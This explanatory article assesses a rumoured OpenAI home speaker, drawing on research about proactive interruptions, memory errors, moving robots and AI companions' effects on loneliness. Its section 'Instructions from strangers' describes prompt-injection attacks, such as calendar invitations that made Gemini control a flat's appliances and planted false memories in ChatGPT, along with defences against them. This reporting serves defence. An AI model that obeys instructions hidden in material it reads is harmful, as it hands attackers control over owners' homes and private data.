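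| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| Step-Audio-R1 with reasoning | 87.6% | 29.1% | 89.3% | 68.0% |

Overall false alarm rates ranged from 16.9% to 86.6%. Reasoning sharply reduced the overall rate for these two models, but both raised more false alarms on household sounds, the task closest to Maya's milk.

Even the best overall result would be poor in a home, because occasions for help are rare there. If 10 of every 1,000 moments called for a remark, a model with Qwen3-Omni's better scores would catch about 7 of them and interrupt needlessly about 167 times. Only about 4% of its interruptions would be welcome, just short of the 5% needed to justify a warning about the milk and nowhere near enough for the clinic's email. OpenAI's models may do much better than these open ones, but they would need a false-alarm rate far below 17%.

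Adding a camera doesn't solve the problem. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on live video, asking them to report events, warn of danger or help with a task such as packing. A correct response scores less the further off its timing is. It loses about 39% at ten seconds, and repeating it halves what is left. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 46.59 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 30. General-purpose models kept talking when there was nothing to add, while models trained specifically for live video tended to give warnings late or not at all.

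### Relevance is not enough

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, separated the question of when to speak from what to say. They had 89 people hold typed conversations in groups of two to four about research topics or trip plans. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed and marked the best moment for each. The researchers then gave 15 AI models these messages and replayed the conversations turn by turn.

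The models chose a moment that somebody in the group had called ideal for only 19.0% of the messages when working live, compared with 57.8% when they could read the whole conversation first. So they could identify a good moment in hindsight but couldn't predict, during the conversation, that a better one was coming. Of their live contributions, 46.4% came before any participant would have accepted them, and only 1.0% came too late for everyone.

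The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 92.8% of cases they justified speaking by arguing that the message fitted the current topic, and in 0.14% they explicitly weighed waiting. Outsiders who did the same live task weren't much better, at 23.7%, with 39.7% of their contributions too early. The task is hard for anyone who can't see what comes next, whereas the original participants judged afterwards. Still, a speaker that talked whenever it had something relevant to say would be tiring to live with.

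An assistant can avoid many needless interruptions by waiting before it speaks. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoken assistant that joins a meeting after reading the document under discussion. If someone gets a fact wrong, it waits a couple of turns and speaks only if nobody has corrected the error. In simulated conversations where a speaker went on to correct the error, the assistant stayed quiet after the correction 97% of the time. Without the waiting rule and the check for corrections, it interrupted before the correction 80% of the time.

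Jarvis also did well in tests with people. In 14 video meetings with 23 participants, it decided to step in 164 times. It was fully right in 148 cases, partly right in 15 and wrong once, though it missed a fair number of errors. However, its job was much narrower than a home speaker's. Jarvis had a document to check claims against, which a speaker listening to a kitchen conversation wouldn't have.

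### What people will put up with

Participants in the Jarvis study found the assistant helpful on the whole, and 14 of the 23 said they would probably use it in their own meetings. They were less keen on being interrupted. Ten preferred a version that raised a virtual hand and waited for permission, five preferred one that spoke without asking, and eight said it depended. The wait for permission was sometimes longer than 50 seconds. One person found repeated corrections "a little embarrassing". Asked where they would not want such an assistant, six named private conversations with family and friends, which a home speaker would overhear.

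People seem more tolerant of interruptions when they have asked for help with a task. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested a system that guides people step by step through jobs such as preparing food. Some of the 20 participants noticed needless interruptions but found them acceptable, because most were reminders that came a little early. One participant said the system misread a reach for cinnamon as a reach for banana slices, then corrected itself.

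A device could also learn its owner's tastes. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated people with varied preferences about timing, tone and how much it should do without permission. It then adjusted to each real user from simple feedback, on the user's own device. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. This is encouraging for a product meant to improve with use, but the participants worked through phone-style scenarios rather than living with the assistant. The first weeks are risky because a new device knows little about its owner, and Xuan and colleagues note that people often switch proactive features off after bad experiences.

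### When the memory is wrong

An assistant can also learn things that aren't true. Suppose Tom asks the speaker for low-salt recipes because an uncle is coming to stay, and the device wrongly records that Maya has high blood pressure. It might leave salty dishes out of her suggestions for months. If she accepts one of the low-salt dinners, it could treat that as confirmation. Maya would get slightly worse advice without ever seeing the false note.

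Outdated facts cause similar trouble. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who returned home to California from Singapore some time ago asks for a takeaway and gets a list of places open in Singapore at five in the morning.

OpenAI measures both kinds of error. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for staying accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite this quick progress, ChatGPT still fails about one in four questions that depend on time. OpenAI wrote these tests to require memory, so ordinary ChatGPT users will see fewer mistakes. A proactive speaker might make more of them, because nearly every personal remark it volunteered would rely on stored information.

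On a screen, ChatGPT can show which chat, file or email contributed to an answer, and users can correct it. OpenAI warns that this list may leave out some of what shaped the answer, and that the summary of a user's memories is also incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes a fact come up less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove the fact fully, a user may have to delete the memory and the chat it came from, and disconnect an app. With a screenless speaker, Maya would have to ask why it keeps suggesting unsalted soup, or look it up on her phone. A cautious design would record the date and source of each fact, let old facts expire, and check with the owner before relying on a guess about anyone's health.

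### Instructions from strangers

A more serious problem is what security researchers call prompt injection. Someone else can put instructions in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and the model may follow them as though its owner had given them. This is possible because language models receive their owner's requests and the material they read as one stream of text, and they can't always tell the two apart.

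A home assistant is an attractive target for attackers because it holds private information, reads messages from strangers and can act on what it reads. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that hostile calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a real flat. They told Google before publishing, and the company added protections. In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could also plant false memories in ChatGPT, which carried over into later conversations.

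Proactive features increase an assistant's exposure to content from strangers. With Pulse, users could let ChatGPT read their Gmail in the background, when they weren't there to notice anything odd. A speaker that checked for useful news all day would read far more of that content.

Published success rates for prompt injection attacks come mostly from AI agents that use a web browser, not from home devices. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Both models and attackers' tools have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be completely solved.

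Developers therefore try to limit both the number of successful attacks and the damage they do. They train models to ignore instructions in outside material and run separate programs that look for suspicious text. They also restrict what an assistant can do after reading something untrusted, and require the owner's approval for important actions. On-screen approval was a nuisance for Maya when her hands were covered in flour, but it stops a hostile email from completing those actions by itself. If OpenAI replaced the screen with a spoken "yes", the device would need to confirm who had said it and what they thought they were agreeing to.

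### One device, several people

Most phones have one user, and ChatGPT's memory reflects that. Since 30 October 2026, people have been able to stay signed in to two accounts on one phone and switch between them, with separate chats and memories, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The user chooses the account by hand, but a speaker in a shared kitchen would have to select it automatically by recognising a voice or face. If it recognised people correctly 98% of the time and the household made 50 requests a day, it would use the wrong person's memory about once a day.

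Perfect recognition would not settle every conflict. Say Maya has an email confirming a restaurant booking for Tom's surprise birthday dinner on Saturday, and Tom asks the speaker whether they are both free that day. Saying no would give him a strong hint, while saying yes would mislead him, and he may make other plans. Keeping their memories separate protects the secret only if the device also refuses to answer questions about Maya's calendar.

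It also gets harder to set a rule for when the device should interrupt. It could add up the expected benefits and harms for everyone in the room and speak when the total is positive. That works for the milk. For a private email, it could let a moderate benefit to several people outweigh a serious embarrassment to one, so the designers should probably give the person whose secret it is a veto.

People in a group often disagree about the best time for a message, even when nothing is secret. In the conversations Wang and colleagues studied, everyone chose the same ideal moment for only 30% of the messages. But 77% had at least one moment that everyone found acceptable, so a device that waits could often find a time that suits the whole group. Those were small groups of willing participants typing about a shared task, and it may be harder to find such a moment for a family talking at breakfast.

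OpenAI would also have to decide who controls the settings. Parents can already manage some memory controls on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account, and OpenAI could extend that arrangement to a household speaker. Sharing a device is more awkward between adults, because whoever set it up might be able to see or delete what it had learned about a partner. A visitor would have no account and no settings to change.

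## Can moving parts make a speaker seem alive?

Ordinary smart speakers stay still, but OpenAI reportedly wants some parts of its device to move on their own, to give owners "a sense that it is alive and not just an object responding to commands". That wording comes from Bloomberg's July report, as quoted in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Researchers have spent decades testing whether embodiment, which means giving an AI system a physical body, changes how people respond to it.

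OpenAI hasn't described the speaker's movement, so the evidence comes from psychology and other robots. There is strong evidence that simple motion can make an object look alive, but much less that people go on enjoying the effect, or that a moving speaker would be better company than a still one with the same voice.

### Why people see intentions in moving shapes

People can see even moving cardboard shapes as alive. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc on a sheet of glass, shifting them slightly between exposures. The shapes moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Of 34 students who wrote down what happened, only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he".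 The rest saw living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story.

The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and half thought the film was about two men fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44 students, watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, so the order of the movements had affected the plot they saw. However, Heider and Simmel had staged a fight and a chase rather than random motion, and they admitted that they couldn't easily describe the film without human words.

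Later researchers worked out which movements matter. Motion that seems to start by itself is a powerful cue that something is alive, according to the review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023). When the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted, they described a crawling animal unprompted. Even newborn babies distinguish self-propelled objects from others, but only if they see the motion begin. Sudden changes of speed or direction also make an object look alive, and so does rising, because an object with no energy of its own would slow down or drop.

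The timing and aim of objects' movements affect how viewers interpret them. If one square runs into another, which then moves off, viewers see a push, unless the delay is more than 140 milliseconds. If the second square darts away before contact, they say it is escaping. In experiments on chasing, viewers stopped noticing the pursuit when the pursuer's heading strayed more than 30 degrees from its target.

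Suppose Maya walks into the kitchen. If part of the speaker is turning at a constant rate, she will probably think of a fan. If the part is still, then lifts and swings towards her as she comes in, the speaker will seem to have noticed her. Swinging in the wrong direction would spoil the effect. Since microphones in such a small body can only roughly locate a sound, the device would probably need its camera to aim the part at her.

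Maya would know that a motor caused the movement, but the speaker might still seem alive to her. The 2023 review argues that the impression of life is largely automatic and persists even when people know the object isn't alive. Some psychologists disagree and think viewers infer a mind from what they see. Viewers' own descriptions can't settle this, because they mix perception with reasoning.

### Apple's expressive lamp

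The study closest to OpenAI's idea comes from Apple. In *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) built a robotic desk lamp with a six-jointed arm, a light, a projector and a camera, partly inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* They asked whether a household object should move only to do its job or also to show what it is attending to and what it is about to do.

They expressed the choice as maximising *F* + *γE*. *F* measures whether the lamp reaches its goal, such as lighting a book. *E* measures how well its movement towards that goal conveys intention, attention, attitude or emotion, and *γ* sets how much *E* counts. A purely functional lamp has *γ* = 0. The formula was a way of thinking about the design. It did not generate the motions in the study, which researchers and animators worked out by hand and recorded in advance.

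The team filmed six tasks in two versions.

| Task | Functional version | Expressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting a photograph | Moves where the user gestures | Also leans towards the object and looks back at the user |
| Projecting instructions | Moves into place and projects a video | Also looks at what the user is doing |
| Reporting a failure | Reaches its limit and reports the error aloud | Hesitates, stretches, looks back and shakes its head before speaking |
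| Reminder to drink water | Points at the cup, lights up and speaks | Also pushes the cup towards the user and looks at them |
| Conversation | Replies in speech | Also looks, points, dances or hangs its head |
| Playing music | Plays without moving | Dances in time |

Hu and colleagues recruited 30 people from their own organisation and kept 21, dropping those who gave incomplete answers or finished in under ten minutes. The participants saw the lamp only on video. After each video, they rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six measures, including engagement, intelligence, human-likeness and their willingness to use it.

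The expressive lamp's average rating was 56.2, only a little above the middle of the scale, and the functional lamp's was 28.8. The gap was clearest for perceived character and least clear for intelligence. Participants compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child, and called the functional one a tool. One thought the functional lamp looked "kinda creepy" in conversation, as if it were staring. The difference in ratings is large, but the statistical test treated the ratings as independent even though the same 21 people gave all of them, so its tiny p-value is not a good measure of how certain the result is.

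In the first three tasks in the table, the practical ones, expressive motion made no significant difference to engagement, perceived intelligence or willingness to interact. Some people found the photography lamp less steady and less predictable. Others disliked movements that had no apparent reason, and one thought they implied that the lamp wasn't paying attention. A participant who believed the lamp's head had no camera thought its glances at some notes looked fake. Older participants were less keen on the expressive version, and one person disliked the noise of the motors.

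The music and conversation tasks are the best comparison for a smart speaker, because in them the functional lamp did little more than play sound or talk. The expressive version scored significantly higher on all six measures in both tasks. It also did so in the water reminder, which matters for a device that is meant to speak without being asked. Many participants were wary of a robot that took the initiative, but one said playfulness made the reminder welcome instead of annoying.

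### Is a body better than a screen or a voice?

Most experiments on embodiment compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen or in virtual reality. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many such experiments to estimate an average effect. It measures the effect as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no difference and negative values appear to favour the robot in the room.

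| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming human-like | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence (feeling that someone is there) | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero, but a body could still make a difference. The interval for engagement only just includes zero and extends to a substantial advantage for the physical robot. Results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, which suggests that bodies help in some situations and not others.

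Earlier reviews were more favourable. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed experiments and found an advantage for robots in the room. A meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler and colleagues found an advantage on objective measures, such as what people did, but not in people's opinions. Esterwood and colleagues did not find this difference between objective measures and opinions for engagement.

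People do what a robot asks more readily when it is in front of them than when it appears on video, according to research summarised in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026). In a well-known experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), the robot made the unusual request that people throw textbooks into a bin. If the effect carries over to a speaker, users might be more likely to follow its advice to go to bed early, but also its bad advice. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a body can magnify both the benefits and the harm of robots that adapt to their users.

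None of these comparisons is between a speaker that moves and one that only talks, which is the choice a buyer of OpenAI's device would face. Fewer studies address that choice, and their findings conflict. *Responsible Personalisation* cites work by Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues in which people learned more from a personalised robot tutor than from a voice alone or a tutor on a screen.

*Botson* (2026), by contrast, found that people who used both a low-cost robot and a voice-only agent rated the voice-only agent more helpful, at 4.33 on average against 2.83. Both ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. When asked which they trusted more for correct or useful answers, participants averaged exactly 3, the neutral point on a scale from 1 to 5. They said the conversation flowed better with the voice-only agent, largely because it sounded more natural, so the test measured the effect of cheap speech synthesis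 as much as the effect of a body.

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with a voice accompanied by an on-screen human figure. Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 with the figure, a small difference given how widely individual scores varied. There is little sign, then, that adding a body increases trust. A natural voice may matter more, and OpenAI already has one in GPT-Live.

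### Living with a moving robot

Longer studies are more useful because the appeal of a new gadget can wear off. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 26 students two weeks of daily exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen did them at home with Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover, and twelve with a chatbot. Both systems used the same language model.

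Blossom's movements were simple. Its head turned from side to side as it spoke, and rose and fell slowly, like breathing, while it waited. The share of replies that revealed strong opinions, judgements or emotions rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last among students with the robot, and fell from 20% to 12% among those with the chatbot. Active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot.

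The robot became more engaging when its novelty should have been fading, which is encouraging for OpenAI. But it also spoke its messages aloud, so its voice may explain part of the difference. The study lasted only two weeks, the groups were tiny, and the exercises were compulsory for the first eight days. A student may also want different things from a kitchen speaker than from a crocheted robot they confide in during a therapy exercise.

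ElliQ is the closest product on the market. Intuition Robotics makes it for older people in the United States. It looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts and a screen, and starts conversations several times a day. The company first showed it in 2017 and released it in 2022. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes the robot's purpose as companionship, entertainment and help with health and daily activities.

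In the most favourable result, 80% of 173 people who used ElliQ for 30 days agreed that it made them feel less lonely. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites this result but mentions no comparison group. The result is better treated as customer feedback from the product's rollout than as an independent trial. People who volunteer for a companion robot may expect it to help, and some would have felt less lonely after a month anyway. The same paper reports that some users found ElliQ's unprompted remarks surprising or annoying, and that other studies recorded complaints of a talkative, intrusive or patronising robot.

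*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports mixed evidence on other companion robots. In a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, loneliness and depression improved in the half who had a care robot, compared with the half who did not. A pilot with a furry wheeled robot called Lovot also reported improvements, but had only 15 participants and no control group. Reductions in loneliness with Hyodol, a robotic doll, were not statistically significant. None of these studies separates the effect of movement from that of conversation, reminders or having something new in the house.

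### What a doughnut can express

OpenAI's speaker would reportedly have parts that move when it responds. Motion that only accompanies speech would mainly signal the speaker's status. It would lack the strongest cue to life, which is starting to move without an obvious cause. OpenAI may plan more than that, but neither of Bloomberg's reports describes specific gestures.

The device's shape makes expression harder. A lamp has something like a head and neck, so people recognise a nod at once. Hu and colleagues note that the same gesture in a more abstract object can be interpreted in more ways. A plain ring has no front, so Maya couldn't tell which way it was facing unless a moving part or a light gave it one. The device is also small. A one-centimetre movement seen from three metres away would span about a fifth of a degree of her vision, less than half the width of the full moon. Maya could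 see it if she was looking, but might easily miss it while cooking.

Self-started movement makes an object seem alive, but some of Apple's participants disliked movement without a clear reason. The safest design would move only when the owner could recognise the reason, such as her arrival or the start of a reply. It would also stay still during practical tasks, where expressive movement improved the lamp least.

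Even a good design could become tiresome. One of Apple's study participants predicted that people would tolerate slow, expressive gestures at first but that the novelty would "quickly fade out". Nobody has tested OpenAI's movements in public. The studies of Blossom, ElliQ and the care robot lasted between two weeks and two months, but someone who pays over $300 for a speaker will expect to keep it for years.

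### When the company switches it off

Some owners do become attached, and they depend on the maker to keep the robot's online service running. Jibo was a talking tabletop robot that danced, apologised and seemed to get nervous. In March 2019 its makers had it announce that the servers behind it would soon shut down. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) quotes the farewell, which included "I've really enjoyed our time together" and ended with a last dance.

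People mourned the home robot Jibo online while fully accepting that it was a machine. According to *It was Tragic* (2025), Elizabeth Carter and colleagues (2020) compared Twitter reactions to the loss of Jibo, another home robot called Kuri, and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity with reactions to the deaths of celebrities and cats. Nobody had lived with Opportunity, so public mourning is weak evidence of how living with a robot affects people.

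Moxie's closure was harder on its users because they were children. The robot was about a foot tall, with large green eyes and a boy's voice, and its maker, Embodied, designed it to teach social and emotional skills. When the company shut down the service, parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading to save their friend. Embodied sent families a letter to help them explain the loss and offered OpenMoxie, a project to keep the robot running. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) judge in *I don't Want You to Die* that OpenMoxie came too late and required too much technical skill.

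The videos don't show how common such distress was. Yang and colleagues found 11 separate clips about the shutdown, chose four that showed distress, and played them to 72 American adults. Their survey therefore covers onlookers' views about responsibility, not owners' experiences. Participants most often blamed the company, and most often suggested that the robot should keep some functions without the internet. One objected to the staged goodbye, saying that programming a companion robot to simulate death "was a choice".

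Yang and colleagues also cite better evidence of lasting attachment, a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. Eighteen families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, and some went on charging it or displayed it somewhere meaningful. People also grieve for chatbots, so attachment doesn't require a body, but a physical device remains in the house after its service ends.

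OpenAI's speaker would probably depend on the company's servers for conversation, as GPT-Live does now. OpenAI could shut down that service while still in business, as it did with Pulse after less than a year. It could follow the survey's suggestion more easily than the makers of a talking robot could, because a speaker that no longer converses can still play music if OpenAI designs it to do so without the servers.

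## What do AI companions do to the people who use them?

Owners who mourn a robot were clearly attached to it, but it may not have done them any good. Most research on whether AI companions benefit people concerns chatbots, which people usually type to on a phone or computer. Nobody has published a study of OpenAI's speaker, so any account of its effects is an inference from these other products.

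Talking to an AI companion tends to make people feel less lonely for a while. The benefit becomes hard to detect over several weeks, and there are signs that people who use AI see less of each other.

### Relief or replacement?

One argument for AI companions is that they could reduce loneliness, which is common. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 30% to 60% of Americans are chronically lonely, a condition associated with depression, anxiety and poor physical health. Even brief company helps. In one programme the paper describes, trained callers phoned people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell over four weeks. Such callers are scarce, but a chatbot costs little, is available at any hour and can reach people who live in remote places or can't easily leave home. If feeling heard is what relieves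 loneliness, and software can produce that feeling, it could help many people who have nobody to talk to.

AI companions may do harm even though they relieve loneliness. Loneliness is unpleasant, which helps push people to seek company, and a chatbot that eases the feeling may also make them less likely to look for it. Friendships need time, and hours spent talking to a companion can't be spent with friends. The company selling the companion also earns more if its users keep coming back, whether or not they are better off.

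Someone might feel better after chatting with an AI companion every evening and still have fewer friends a year later. Studies therefore need to measure how people feel just after a conversation separately from any effect on their lives weeks or months later.

The result also depends on what researchers compare the chatbot with. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to learn how chatbots affect people and society, researchers should compare using one with what people would otherwise have been doing. In practice, researchers choose convenient comparisons, such as strangers, YouTube, a diary or doing nothing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games.

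### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known experiments suggesting that AI companions benefit their users. In April 2023, they had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities, including talking to a chatbot, and rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 with instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative. The researchers presented it to some participants as a person.

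| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size *d* is the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. With an effect of 0.25, a random score from after the chat would be lower than a random score from before it about 57% of the time.

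The chatbot did about as well as the human, but the human was a stranger doing the same paid online task, not a friend. The fall in the YouTube group was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the chatbot beat YouTube, because the groups were small and the two falls differed by less than four points. Only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed they were talking to a person. The analysis left out the rest, so those who remained were no longer a random sample.

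A year later, the team spent a week testing a better chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, remembered earlier conversations and sent a message if the user went quiet for two minutes. The 314 people who completed all seven daily sessions rated their loneliness at 36.6 on average before a session and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. A control group of 362 people only reported their loneliness each day. The chatbot users were less lonely after their sessions than the control group, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

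There is little sign that the relief built up over the week. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among the chatbot users, but it fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like somebody checking in. After a sharp drop on the first day, each session reduced loneliness by a similar amount, so the chatbot seems to have eased the same loneliness again every day.

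In another experiment, 1,381 people talked to the companion, to an assistant that gave no emotional responses, or to a very limited chatbot for sums and grammar. The chatbot's competence helped explain why loneliness fell, but feeling heard mattered more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did. If this carries over to OpenAI's device, its traits as a companion would relieve loneliness much more than its help with the calendar.

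A two-week trial led by the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than writing the diary entry did. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

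The review fairly objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered previous sessions. But much of what another student offers, and a chatbot doesn't, is the chance to make a real friend and meet that friend's friends. The review also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion did better than students without the app. That study doesn't show whether another daily activity would have helped just as much.

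The findings of the Canadian trial and of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments are consistent, because the experiments measured how people felt straight after a chat, while the trial measured how they felt after two weeks. A chatbot can make people feel better right after a chat without making them feel better two weeks later.

### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial and published the results in March 2025 in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed the trial. Participants had to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

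The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of ChatGPT. One was text only. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode, the predecessor of GPT-Live, with instructions to be either warm and engaging or neutral and professional. The researchers also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as how to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

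By the end, participants were on average less lonely and socialised less than at the start. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. De Freitas's control group became less lonely just by answering questions, and the same may have happened here.

The table gives the main comparisons. Those in the first two rows hold the total time spent with ChatGPT constant.

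| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either voice, compared with text | Lower | None reported | Lower | Lower |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Higher | None reported | Lower | Lower |
| Longer use, compared with shorter use | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Despite the favourable result for voice, people who used the neutral voice for a long time socialised less and had more problematic use (compulsive or unhealthy use) than people who used text for as long. The effects of discussing personal topics faded with longer use.

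This trial is the closest to OpenAI's speaker because two-thirds of the groups could talk to the model aloud. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so novelty may explain some of voice mode's advantage. People who are assigned a topic and a voice also may not behave like people who choose to buy a talking device.

### Why heavy use proves less than it seems to

The last row of that table attracted the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence there. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy users may have differed from light users before the trial, or something may have happened to them during it.

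Suppose Tom joins such a trial and loses his job in the second week. He now sees fewer people, feels worse and spends some of his empty afternoons talking to ChatGPT. In the data he is a heavy user who became lonelier and socialised less, although the job loss caused all three. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day doesn't correct for this, because he lost his job after that.

The trial's figures suggest that ChatGPT use and socialising affect each other. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and longer use went with a decline in socialising (−0.217). The second correlation is stronger, but it accounts for less than 5% of the variation between people. Phang and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis can't identify causes.

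Holding time constant could hide some of the harm a voice does. If a warm voice keeps people talking for longer, and the extra talking harms them, comparing only people who talked for equally long would miss that harm. This is a real possibility, because the engaging voice with no set topic, which is the combination most like a friendly speaker in a kitchen, was also the most common one among the heaviest tenth of users.

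In a survey of 20,847 American adults, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, people who used AI every day had more depressive symptoms than people who didn't use it, even after adjusting for factors such as age and income. This doesn't show that AI caused the symptoms, since depressed people may turn to AI more often.

### A small group with most of the emotion

Alongside the trial, OpenAI examined how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. No person read the conversations. They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

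Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most rarely or never set off a given classifier. The signals appeared regularly for the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. Over time, most power users showed fewer signals or no change, while a small group showed more. In an OpenAI survey with 4,076 replies, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did.

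An average can easily miss a group this small. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have affected 400,000 people.

The classifiers also fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text, which matters for a device that people can only talk to. In the trial, however, people assigned to voice did not clearly have more emotional conversations than people assigned to text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want that kind of conversation choose voice. A speaker would also attract people who only want a timer, so its typical owner might be less emotionally involved than today's typical voice user. There would still be a small group of highly involved users.

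### Do the later trials agree?

A larger trial from late 2025 found that people were no better off after a month of conversation with an AI. Its results added to concerns about attachment, and a smaller 2026 trial added to concerns about lost human contact.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people are affected when a model acts more eager to befriend them. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding or subtracting this pattern made the model warmer or colder in measured steps. They made five versions and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

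In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. The warm versions were no more helpful at any stage. Signs of attachment grew during that month. When conversations ended, users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness on average than users of the cold ones. The sadness increased over time, mostly in the last week, when users were about to lose the model. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions.

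Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as in gambling. Kirk and colleagues see an early sign of that here, since people enjoyed the warm model less over time but became more attached to it. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve users' psychological or social health.

Kirk's result is worrying because people felt less understood even as their attachment grew. Growing attachment alone isn't a disorder, and it often happens in human relationships too as novelty fades. A designer can't avoid the effect by aiming for moderate warmth, because moderately warm versions were both the most appealing and the most habit-forming. On a scale where 0 is the model's default manner and 1 is the warmest version, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

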